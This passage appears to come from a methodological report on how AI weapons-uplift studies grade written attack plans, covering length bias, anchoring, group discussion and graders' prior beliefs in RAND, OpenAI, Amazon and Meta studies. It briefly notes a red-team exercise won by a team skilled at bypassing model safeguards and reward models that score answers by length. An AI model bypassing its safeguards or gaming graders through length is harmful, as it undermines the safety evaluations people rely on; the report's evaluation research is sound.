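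These laboratory results are hard to compare with scores for written weapons plans. In the Amazon study, technical experts gave model-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, and operational experts gave them 25%. The closeness of these figures to the 5.2% success rate and the 27.0% forecast is coincidental. Amazon's figures are estimates of the chance that a whole attack would succeed, including obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The 5.2% is the share of people who completed a few tasks in a laboratory that already had the equipment, with unlimited attempts. The two studies also used different models and participants. OpenAI's scores are also hard to compare, because nobody knows how much a gain of 0.88 points on a 10-point scale would change a person's chance of success.

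Hong and colleagues did not ask graders to score written plans from their participants, so their results cannot show whether graders overrate plans, or whether they overrate model-assisted plans more than others. A future trial could test this with harmless tasks. Participants would write a plan before entering the laboratory, blinded graders would estimate each plan's chance of success, and organisers would compare the estimates with the results. The tasks would have to be easier than those in Hong and colleagues' study, because nine successes among 153 people are too few to show whether graders had ranked the plans correctly.

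### Rubrics and scoring errors first

An item-by-item rubric directs graders to specific content, which should leave less room for a general impression of quality. Longer answers still have an advantage, because they have more chances to satisfy each item. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the expected answers to 1,536 medical questions into 6,411 criteria. To discourage unsafe guesses, they gave no points to an answer that contained any of a set of safety-critical errors.

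Even criteria this narrow require judgment. When physicians checked whether answers had applied medical evidence correctly to a patient, their agreement with the reference judgment, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.48 to 0.69 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Graders would probably have the same difficulty with a weapons rubric item such as "the method suits the available equipment".

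A model answer may help more than detailed criteria. Lin found that removing the criteria from a rubric made no measurable difference when judges could still see the official answer. Removing the answer as well lowered reliability from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. However, exam questions usually have one accepted answer, while a plan can reach its goal in many ways. A grader who compares every plan with one example might reject a workable alternative.

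Another remedy is to have graders list a plan's errors before they score its overall quality. This should slow down a grader who has already formed a good impression, but finding an error may not lower the score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 papers to contradict the rest of the text. More than nine in ten reviews by language models quoted at least one wrong value, yet the scores hardly fell. Removing the experiments and every table lowered scores from the strongest reviewer, Claude Opus, by about 6 points out of 100, but didn't lower scores from the smallest, Haiku.

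It is possible to quote a wrong number without recognising that it is wrong, and a human specialist may be much less forgiving. A sensible precaution is to decide before grading how many marks to deduct for each kind of error. Anthropic's list of critical failures does this for the worst errors. Graders can still miss one of these errors in fluent text, but if they find it, they can't give the plan a high mark.

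### Adjusting scores for length

Length adjustment subtracts points from longer answers. Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and found that scores rose by 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every 1,000 extra characters. They then used that figure to adjust the scores of ten models. The ranking on cases from real laboratory records did not change, but on simpler cases a different model moved into second place. A similar adjustment for AI research assistants changed scores by less than 0.01 (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, *NoeVera*, 2026).

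Zhao and colleagues caution that their figure mixes the effects of length and content, because a model asked for a detailed answer adds information as well as words. This matters most in an uplift study, where the added information may be what the model contributes.

Suppose that plans in the model arm are 400 words longer and score 0.8 points higher, and that across all the plans each extra 100 words is associated with 0.2 more points. The usual adjustment for length subtracts 0.8 points and leaves no uplift, whatever the extra words contain.

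| Invented case: the extra 400 words | True uplift | Uplift after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Padding that graders rewarded | 0 | 0 |
| Half the gain from padding, half from useful detail | 0.4 | 0 |
| Useful detail | 0.8 | 0 |

In the last two cases, the model helped participants include something useful, and the adjustment for length removed that help because the useful material took up space. A fixed length penalty has the same weakness. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI system tested on HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark that subtracts about 0.03 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. After the developers shortened the system's answers from an average of 4,383 characters to 2,789, its score rose from 0.617 to 0.627. If those scores include the penalty, the shorter answers avoided a deduction of roughly 0.047 but gained only 0.011, so they would have lost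 about 0.036 in marks for content.

Suppressing a grader's response to length can also show that it relied on little else. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of five reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The researchers suppressed the reward models' response to length and gave them pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. When the correct solution was the longer one, three models became clearly more accurate and a fourth changed little. The fifth model's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about chance, so it had apparently been choosing by length.

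A better adjustment would use the effect of padding alone. Organisers could add words but no content to some finished plans, as in the padding test described above, and have different graders score the two versions. If 400 words of padding raised scores by 0.2 points, they would subtract 0.2 from the 0.8-point gain and report an uplift of 0.6. The padding would have to resemble what chatbots write, and a specialist would have to confirm that it added nothing useful. Until someone has measured how padding affects weapons graders' scores, organisers should publish the unadjusted difference as the main result and the adjusted one beside it.

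## Anchoring on earlier scores, reference answers and other graders

A score or reference answer that graders have already seen can influence them as much as the text they are grading. In a weapons evaluation, this anchor could be a colleague's or an autograder's score, the reference answer in a rubric, or the score the grader gave the same plan a week earlier.

### From a wheel of fortune to professional judgment

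*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was above or below that number, and then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Psychologists divide the difference between the estimates (20 points) by the difference between the anchors (55 points) to get the anchoring index, which here is about 36%.

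The basic anchoring effect replicates well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found effects at least as large as the original ones.

Anchoring also affects professionals. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents tour a house and read an information pack that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The anchoring index was 41%, compared with 48% for students with no experience of property. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. The average sentence was 5.3 months after a roll of 3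 and 7.8 months after a roll of 9, an index of about 42%. These samples were small, and the large replication used mostly students and online volunteers, so the size of the effect among professionals is less certain than its existence.

A colleague's score, unlike a roll of the dice, contains information about the plan, so a grader should give it some weight. Problems arise when the grader gives it too much weight, or when organisers later treat the two graders' scores as independent.

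Exam boards have faced this problem for decades, because a second examiner often receives a script with the first examiner's marks still on it. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before re-marking them*, found that second marks were closer to the first when the original marks and comments were visible. Closer agreement does not necessarily mean better marking, because the marks also agree more closely when the second examiner repeats the first one's mistakes.

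Scores suggested by AI can influence graders even more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, after showing them a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

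Anchoring matters for weapons grading because Gupta and colleagues suggest that future studies could save money by having AI systems score plans first and human experts validate the scores. They add that this would need careful calibration against fully human grading to avoid systematic bias. If an autograder overrates polished plans and experts stay close to its scores, the bias would carry over into scores recorded as human. Organisers could measure anchoring by showing experts the AI's score for only a random half of the plans.

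People may also anchor on their own earlier scores, which would make a second round of scoring less useful. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 108 researchers. Some reviewed a flawed version of a paper, then saw a corrected version and revised their scores, while others saw only the corrected version. The flawed version got lower scores at first, but the revised scores were no lower than those from reviewers who never saw the flaws. So experts can abandon a first score when they have a clear reason to.

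A reference answer is an anchor that organisers choose deliberately. OpenAI based its rubrics on "gold-standard performance" of each task. A shared standard gives graders a common idea of what a 10 looks like, but they may also take off marks for departures from it that would make no practical difference. Calibration answers that graders mark just before the real ones can anchor their scores in a similar way.

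### Experts who see other experts' scores

Grant reviewing closely resembles weapons grading because in both cases experts score a written plan for work that nobody has done. *Conservatism Gets Funded* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two field experiments with 369 expert evaluators and 97 medical research proposals. Each evaluator scored a proposal alone, saw other reviewers' scores, which the researchers had arranged to be higher or lower, and could then change the first score. Evaluators did not know who the other reviewers or the applicants were.

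The evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Their written comments suggest that they went back to the proposal to look for more weaknesses after seeing lower scores, but tended to become more confident in their original judgment after seeing higher ones. Lane and colleagues also suspect that experts worry about looking too lenient.

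In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues describe in more detail what appears to be the first of these two experiments. The other reviewers' scores were invented, so they contained no information about the proposal. Even so, the 247 reviewers who saw them changed their own scores 47% of the time. They lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time.

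Very highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24% less often than others, and women changed theirs 13% more often than men, although everyone was anonymous. An average taken after such an exchange therefore gives extra weight to the reviewers least willing to reconsider, whether or not they are right.

### The RAND study

The RAND Corporation developed the Delphi process in the 1950s and 1960s to combine experts' opinions without letting one person dominate. In its original form, experts answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. In *The Delphi Method* (1969), Dalkey reported experiments, mostly with students answering factual questions, in which this anonymous feedback usually made the group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate.

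Mouton and colleagues cite Dalkey's work in their red-team study, but their graders met in person. Four biology experts and four security experts first scored the plans alone, each in their own field, and then spent two days together. The grader who gave the lowest score spoke first, then the one who gave the highest, and then the others added any points that nobody had raised. Everyone then scored again, and only those scores counted.

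The main comparison involved 12 teams. The four with only the internet averaged 3.52 on the 9-point scale, and the eight that also had a model averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Teams with one of the two models scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points below. Neither difference was significant. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect one of 0.22.

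The meeting changed the scores more than the models did, lowering them by over half a point on average. In their conclusion, Mouton and colleagues describe these changes as modest and note that the graders had mostly agreed from the start. Half a point is indeed modest on this scale, where a full point separates, say, a plan with "multiple flaws" from one with "several modest flaws".

If scores fell by the same amount in both arms, the difference between the arms would not change. Readers can't check whether they did, because the report contains only the final scores. If the meeting had lowered the average score by 0.65 points for model-assisted plans and 0.43 for internet-only plans, it would account for the whole 0.22-point difference.

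### Why the scores fell

Graders moving closer together can't by itself explain the fall in the average score. Suppose four graders give a plan 2, 4, 4 and 6, an average of 4. If the highest and lowest graders each move one point towards the others, the average is still 4. It falls only if the high scorer moves further than the low scorer. If the 6 becomes a 4 and the 2 becomes a 2.5, the average drops to about 3.6.

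There are several possible reasons for such a lopsided change:

- **The graders corrected real errors.** RAND's scale defines most of its levels by the flaws in a plan. Each grader probably noticed some flaws that the others missed, so pooling them would lower an accurate score. This fits weapons plans well, because a single fatal flaw can stop an attack however good the rest of the plan is.
- **They anchored on the first speaker.** The first explanation they heard was always the case for the lowest score.
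- **They felt pressure from the group.** A grader who had given a 6 may not have wanted to look naive after a colleague listed the plan's faults. The grant reviewers showed a similar lean towards criticism without even meeting.
- **They read more critically the second time.** Graders who had now seen all the plans might have lowered their scores without any discussion.

The study can't separate these explanations, because the speaking order was the same for every plan discussed at the meeting and the organisers did not have graders rescore any plans without a discussion. Knowing which scores changed after which comments would help a little. A grader who lowers a score after hearing about a specific error has probably corrected the score, but one who lowers it after hearing only that a colleague gave a 2 may have anchored on that number.

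The reason scores fall after discussion matters because the size of the fall depends on how much graders disagree. If every grader gives a plan a 4, its score is unlikely to change much. If graders disagree more about model-assisted plans than about other plans, perhaps because polished text impresses some and irritates others, a discussion that favors the lower scores will reduce the model arm's scores more and hide uplift. But if the discussion mainly exposes real flaws that good prose had hidden, the same fall makes the comparison more accurate.

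### The plan that skipped the meeting

The late plan that took first place without a discussion came from a team with expertise in bypassing models' safeguards. Two biology experts and two security experts graded it, half the usual number. Their averages of 5.50 and 5.00 gave a combined score of 5.24, compared with 5.11 for the runner-up, which averaged 5.50 and 4.75.

Taking half a point off both of the late plan's marks reduces its score to 4.74. It would have lost first place by losing only 0.13 points, about a quarter of the average fall. But it would very probably have stayed in the top two, because the next plan scored 4.32.

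Which team came first therefore depends on the grading procedure, but RAND's broader findings do not. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the people on a team mattered more than access to a model, based on this team's success and the poor scores of two teams with little knowledge of biology or language models. Even at 4.74, the late plan would have scored more than a point higher than every other plan for the same scenario. The half-point difference also doesn't change the finding that no plan reached 7, the minimum score for a satisfactory plan.

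Walsh reported that the late team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams, but did not mention that its score came from a different procedure, without the discussion. The late team's score was 1.9 times the 2.81 average of the two main model-assisted teams in the same scenario, and would have been 1.7 times that average with the half-point deduction.

The main text and endnotes of the RAND report don't mention blinding. According to one endnote, two of the graders were RAND researchers and two worked at Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that helped to design and run the study. The others were a retired senior military officer, a member of a campus police department and two people in biotechnology investment. The 45 people who wrote the plans also came from RAND and Gryphon, so half of the graders may have been reading their colleagues' work. Even if the organisers did hide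 which teams had a model, blinding is fragile when graders meet, because one who has guessed can tell the others. The experts who graded the late plan might also have guessed whose it was because it arrived separately.

### Whether the first speaker matters

A much larger experiment casts some doubt on whether the first speaker caused the fall in RAND's scores. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, varied who opened the discussion of 1,544 papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed. They asked the most positive reviewer to start for a random half of the papers, and the most negative reviewer for the rest.

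Not everyone complied, but the people who opened the discussions still had very different initial scores, averaging 4.03 out of 6 in the positive group and 2.76 in the negative group. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the positive group should have had a higher acceptance rate. Its rate was slightly lower, 21% against 25%, and that difference could be due to chance (95% interval from 8 points lower to 1 point higher).

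The average score rose by 0.01 points in both groups, but reviewers disagreed less after discussion. The standard deviation of each paper's scores started at about 1.1 and fell by 0.23 points in one group and 0.21 in the other. Reviewers moved towards the average of their initial scores regardless of who spoke first.

These discussions differed from RAND's in several ways that could weaken the effect of order. The reviewers typed about four messages per paper on a website, and could read all the written reviews before anyone commented. They had also read the authors' replies, which may have raised some scores and offset a tendency to dwell on weaknesses. RAND's graders met in person, and the only person they heard from who could defend the plan was the colleague who had scored it highest.

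Earlier laboratory research found a stronger effect. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, McGuire and others showed in 1987 that the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than the average of its members' initial opinions. But the people who spoke first in that research had chosen to, and they may have been more forceful in general. In a January 2026 review of randomised experiments in live peer review, Boudreau considers causal research on the subject limited. The conference trial is the best evidence on speaking order so far. Discussing weaknesses may not be why the RAND graders' scores fell, but if it was, the trial suggests that having the highest scorer speak first would not have prevented the fall.

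### Second opinions that are not independent

OpenAI used a sequence of checks instead of a meeting. A second expert "confirmed" the first expert's scores, and an autograder then checked them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the second expert saw those scores before forming an opinion, though the word "confirmed" suggests so. It also doesn't report how many scores the second expert or the autograder flagged, or what happened to those scores.

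Checking a visible score is a good way to catch slips, such as points the first expert forgot to award, but it rarely reveals whether that expert is too harsh or too generous. The table shows what happens if a second grader moves part of the way from their own opinion towards a visible first score. In this example, the two graders would have been two points apart if they had graded independently, and the organisers average their scores. The last column gives the remaining random error, with a single grader's error set at 1.

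| Invented case: second grader's move towards the first score | Gap that organisers see | Random error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 points | 0.71 |
| 40%, roughly the anchoring index in the experiments above | 1.2 points | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.4 points | 0.91 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

Moderate anchoring barely affects the accuracy of the average, but it makes the graders appear to agree much more than they do, which would mislead anyone who uses their agreement as evidence of reliable scoring. It could also disable a safeguard like Amazon's, which calls in an extra grader when two scores differ by at least three points. With a 40% pull, graders whose real opinions were four points apart would give scores only 2.4 points apart, too close to trigger the extra grader. Amazon's two graders in each field scored independently, which avoids this problem. The extra grader should not see the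 first two scores either.

If the second expert in OpenAI's study changed only obvious mistakes, the final scores were close to the bottom row of the table and depended almost entirely on one person.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six-hour exercises in which Meta had teams of two plan a biological or chemical attack, with or without a Llama 3 model. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans. Meta then used a "robust Delphi process" to reduce bias and variability before pooling the scores, and found no significant uplift.

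Discussion almost always reduces variability, as the conference trial showed, but it may not reduce bias. Showing that it does would require something to compare the scores with, such as plans of known quality or a second panel. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a study of this kind by Hofer and colleagues (2000), in which doctors reviewed the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two reviewers in a pair agree more with each other but no more with reviewers in other pairs, which suggests that each pair settled on its own answer without getting closer to the right one.

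For the same reason, an agreement statistic calculated after a Delphi process shows little about the graders' reliability. Organisers should calculate it from the scores graders gave before they heard from one another.

### Averaging, discussion and speaking order

Averaging independent scores, as Amazon did, is the simplest protection against anchoring on other graders. Random errors tend to cancel, no grader's confidence or seniority affects another's scores, and disagreements remain visible.

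Averaging also discards knowledge that only one grader has. Suppose three graders give a plan 7 and a fourth, who has noticed that a crucial step can't work, gives it 2. The average is 5.75, although every grader would give it a 2 after hearing about the flaw. Amazon's extra grader might not notice the flaw either. If the first two scores in a field were 7 and 2, a third score of 7 would raise the average from 4.5 to 5.3. Discussion solves this problem, which is a good reason to use it for plans that cross several specialities.

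As a compromise for future studies, Mouton and colleagues propose that graders work mostly at different times and discuss only the plans on which their scores differ widely. This would save a lot of time. Any lowering of scores through discussion would also be limited to those plans, but this could distort the comparison between the arms if the plans came mostly from one arm. Organisers who use this approach should report how many plans from each arm were discussed and how far their scores moved.

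A random speaking order removes the systematic advantage that RAND's procedure gave to the lowest scorer, but graders may still follow whoever speaks first. Some plans would score too high and others too low, so the bias would become random error, which averaging over many plans can reduce. The conference trial suggests that the gain may be small, but drawing lots takes almost no effort.

Written exchanges in the original Delphi style probably offer more protection than a change of order. Graders would lock their first scores, then list the errors they had found, anonymously and without scores. Everyone would read the combined list, check each alleged error against the plan, and rescore in private. The group would learn what the fourth grader found without learning that a respected colleague gave the plan a 2. Graders might still look only for weaknesses, so the form should also include questions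 about what in the plan would work and which alleged errors aren't errors.

Whichever procedure they choose, organisers should publish the average for each arm before and after the discussion. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the discussion, and if it doesn't, they need not decide which set of averages is more accurate.

A study with enough plans could also show why discussion lowers scores. Organisers could randomly divide the plans into three groups. Graders would rescore the first group alone, discuss the second with the lowest scorer speaking first, and discuss the third with the highest scorer speaking first. A fall in the first group's scores would suggest that graders read more critically the second time. A difference between the second and third groups would suggest that speaking order affects scores. If the fall varied between plans with a standard deviation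 of 0.8 points (an invented figure), detecting a half-point difference between two groups with 80% probability would take about 40 plans in each. RAND had 15 plans, but Amazon had about 700.

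## Expert surveys and split panels as evidence of prior beliefs

None of the evaluations described so far reports what its graders believed about AI and weapons before they read a plan, but surveys of similar specialists show that such beliefs differ widely.

### What specialists forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first with no conditions and then assuming that AI had reached certain abilities.

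| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| Models match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Models had already met the virology condition. In the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent did not expect this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers put the risk at 1.5%, five times their headline figure. They might have revised the 1.5% estimate too, since someone who learns that a feared ability arrived years early without an epidemic could reasonably decide that it matters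 less.

In a newer survey, specialists erred in the other direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared different groups' forecasts for Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which about 5% of novices with models and 7% without them completed the core tasks. The 30 superforecasters predicted 16% with models and 8% without, and the 17 virology experts predicted 40% and 30%. The 30 biosecurity experts' predictions fell in between. The groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance, but the virologists' knowledge of the techniques didn't make their forecasts more accurate.

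The virologists expected models to add about 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. If they graded plans the same way, they would overrate both arms' plans by a similar amount.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The range also narrowed considerably, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so some may have moved towards the group.

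People who specialise in biological risk may worry about it more than other forecasters. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that biorisk experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament generally gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than superforecasters, except for natural pathogens. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) lists the forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of the world's population by 2100: 10.25% from domain experts and 4% from superforecasters. The gap may exist because specialists know more about the danger, or because people who already fear it are more likely to enter the field. The 2025 survey found similar forecasts in both groups, so specialists don't always give higher ones.

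Some specialists have taken firm public positions. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun holds that language models add nothing meaningful to what search engines and libraries offer on biological and chemical weapons, and that building such a weapon takes practical expertise a model can't provide. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on the need for tacit knowledge (skill gained through practice that is hard to write down) may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses. Someone who agrees with LeCun would expect a novice with an accurate plan to fail in the lab, while someone who agrees with Brent and McKelvey would not assume this. *International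 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Experts are just as divided about AI in general. When 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each picked their three greatest concerns from 24 AI risks, "weapons & cyberattacks" was the most common choice, but only 26.8% picked it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of that risk with those of language models. The middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%, and the models' from 3.5% to 15.8%. A panel of autograders might therefore agree more closely than human graders about how dangerous a plan is, but only because the models have similar priors.

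### Whether beliefs change the judged quality of evidence

In the classic experiment on this question, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave two invented studies to 24 students who strongly supported the death penalty and 24 who strongly opposed it. One study found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it doesn't. The studies used different methods, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. Students rated how well each study had been conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study they agreed with 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated the one they agreed with 1.8 points higher.

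This result, known as biased assimilation, replicates well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, gave similar materials to 118 people online and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports the same pattern among about 660 people with opposing views on whether violent video games cause harm. Those who believed the games were harmful rated a study that supported their view 1.5 points above one that didn't, and sceptics favoured their own side by 0.8 points. These gaps are roughly 1.3 and 0.6 standard deviations, much larger than the 0.23 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found for unblinded clinical assessors. But the topic was contentious and the readers had no detailed rubric, so weapons graders would probably show a smaller effect.

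The 1979 experiment is also famous for the claim that mixed evidence drives opposing camps further apart, which has held up poorly. The experiment had no control group and asked participants to report how much their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people received on each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that genuine polarisation occurs infrequently. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Conflicting Evidence May Not Change Minds but Strong Evidence Can* (2025) describes research by the psychologist Stephanie Anglin in which people were more willing to change their beliefs when the evidence was of high quality. A sceptical grader could therefore learn something from a good plan and still mark it too low, and the organisers record only the mark.

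Scientists show biased assimilation too. For *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler mailed descriptions of an invented experiment on extrasensory perception (ESP) to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 sceptics (30%) replied, according to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blogger's account of the paper. Both groups rated experiments higher when the results matched their beliefs, and the sceptics may have done so slightly more. The effect was larger for general judgments of merit than for specific analytical ones, which is another reason to prefer detailed rubrics.

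Training helps people find faults without necessarily making them impartial. Doebel and Hassani (2023), in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, found that graduate students and faculty noticed weak experimental results that undergraduates missed, but that prior beliefs particularly influenced these psychological scientists' evaluations. Seniority may not reduce bias either. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022), in *The Null Result Penalty*, showed economists descriptions of studies that differed only in whether the result was statistically significant. The economists rated studies with null results as lower in quality and less precise, although the stated precision was the same. The penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students.

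All these experiments asked people to judge studies that reported a finding. A weapons plan doesn't report one, and the closest equivalent is that the plan looks workable. Lord and colleagues suggested that people accept evidence they agree with at face value and examine evidence they disagree with critically. If so, a grader who believes that amateurs always fail would search a convincing plan for hidden flaws, while a worried grader might stop looking sooner.

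Blinding wouldn't prevent graders' prior beliefs from affecting how closely they check each plan. If a model makes plans look more workable, sceptical graders will examine more of the model arm's plans closely and find more of their errors, even without knowing where the plans came from. Worried graders would check the weaker plans more thoroughly, because failure surprises them.

### When distrust is reasonable

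Doubting a surprising result is often sensible because, as the political scientist Anthony Fowler points out, Bayes' rule implies that more surprising results are more likely to be wrong. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that people trust a source less after it makes an unexpected claim, which is also reasonable because unreliable sources make more such claims. Hahn and Harris (2014) argue that much research on bias shows only that people process information in ways that look biased. To establish a bias, researchers would have to compare people's judgments with an ideal reasoner's and show that the differences are systematic and make the judgments less accurate.

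Bayes' rule multiplies the odds someone gives a claim beforehand by the strength of the new evidence:

**odds after reading = odds before reading × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true**

Suppose a sceptical grader gives attempts of a certain kind a 5% chance of success, and a worried grader gives them 40%. Both read the same plan and agree that a plan this good is three times as likely to come from an attempt that would succeed as from one that would fail. The sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 19, which become 3 to 19, or about 14%. The worried grader starts with odds of 2 to 3, which become 6 to 3, or about 67%. Both have reasoned correctly, but their estimates are now 53 percentage points apart, up from 35 before they read the plan.

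These differences don't cancel out when researchers compare two arms. The table also includes an internet-only plan of a quality that is only 1.5 times as likely if the attempt would work as if it would fail.

| Invented case | Sceptical grader | Worried grader |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| After the internet-only plan | 7.3% | 50.0% |
| After the model-assisted plan | 13.6% | 66.7% |
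| Apparent uplift, in percentage points | 6.3 | 16.7 |

Amazon's standard counts a gain of at least 10 percentage points in a likelihood as material uplift. The worried grader would find material uplift by that standard, but the sceptic would not. A panel that starts from a very low probability can rarely report a 10-point gain, whatever the model contributes.

Nobody can estimate whether an attack would succeed without relying on prior beliefs, but those beliefs should not affect a score for technical accuracy. A correct step is still correct even if the person who wrote it would probably fail to carry it out. A grader who lowers the accuracy score because success seems unlikely, and then uses that score to estimate the chance of success, counts the same belief twice. If this doubt halves the strength of the evidence from 3 to 1.5, the sceptic's estimate falls from 14% to 7%.

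General scientific knowledge is also a prior belief, and graders need it to judge accuracy. A chemist should doubt a shortcut that contradicts what is known about a reaction, and may reasonably check the rest of the plan more carefully. Beliefs about amateurs, terrorists or chatbots don't help a grader judge whether the chemistry is right.

### The gap between Amazon's panels

Amazon's study shows how much two panels can differ over the same plans. Gupta and colleagues averaged each panel's estimates for the model-assisted plans and compared the lower average with a threshold based mainly on past plots.

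| Outcome | Technical panel | Operational panel | Threshold | Same result with either panel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, weapon delivered | 11% | 23% | 55% | Yes |
| Chemical, mass casualties | 11% | 19% | 3% | Yes |
| Biological, weapon delivered | 7% | 25% | 26% | Yes |
| Biological, mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% | No |
| Radiological, weapon delivered | 23% | 25% | 7% | Yes |
| Radiological, mass casualties | 21% | 21% | 2% | Yes |
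| Nuclear, material delivered | 8% | 14% | 17% | Yes |

Only one of the seven results, mass casualties from biological plans, depended on the choice of panel. That choice would not have changed the study's overall conclusion about biology, because the conclusion also required material uplift over the internet, which Gupta and colleagues did not find. But the biological delivery result was close. The operational panel put the chance at 29% for plans that participants had revised with the model, above the 26% threshold, and at 21% for plans written with the model from the start.

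Taking the lower figure makes sense if each panel judged only its own half of the problem. An attack needs both the science and the operation to work, so its chance of success can't be higher than the chance of either. If the two were independent, the chance of mass casualties would be 2.6% × 19.6%, or about 0.5%. But both panels were instructed to judge the plan "in its entirety". If they did, their figures are two estimates of the same probability, and there is no particular reason to think the lower one is more accurate. The average of the two is about 11%, well above the threshold.

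The panels' different knowledge could explain the gap even if their prior beliefs were the same. A biologist may spot an error that would ruin the attempt, while a former police officer may assume that the science works and concentrate on whether the attacker would be caught. The figures for the other weapons support this explanation. The operational panel gave almost the same chance of mass casualties for chemical (19%), biological (19.6%) and radiological (21%) plans, while the technical panel's estimates ranged from 2.6% to 21%. The operational experts, who mostly worked across several types of weapon, apparently took little account of the scientific differences between the weapons.

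A fixed belief that about one attack in five would succeed could produce the same flat pattern. A general tendency to give higher estimates is a less likely explanation, because the two panels agreed on radiological plans. The published averages aren't enough to determine how much of the biological gap comes from knowledge and how much from prior beliefs.

An additional test could show whether missing knowledge or prior beliefs better explain the gap between the panels. Before grading the plans, both panels would estimate how often such attempts succeed. After grading, organisers would give the operational experts a list of the scientific errors the technical experts had found, without any scores, and ask for new estimates. If the new estimates fell to about the technical panel's level, missing knowledge would explain most of the gap. If the operational experts had started with much higher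 estimates and barely changed them, prior beliefs would be the better explanation.

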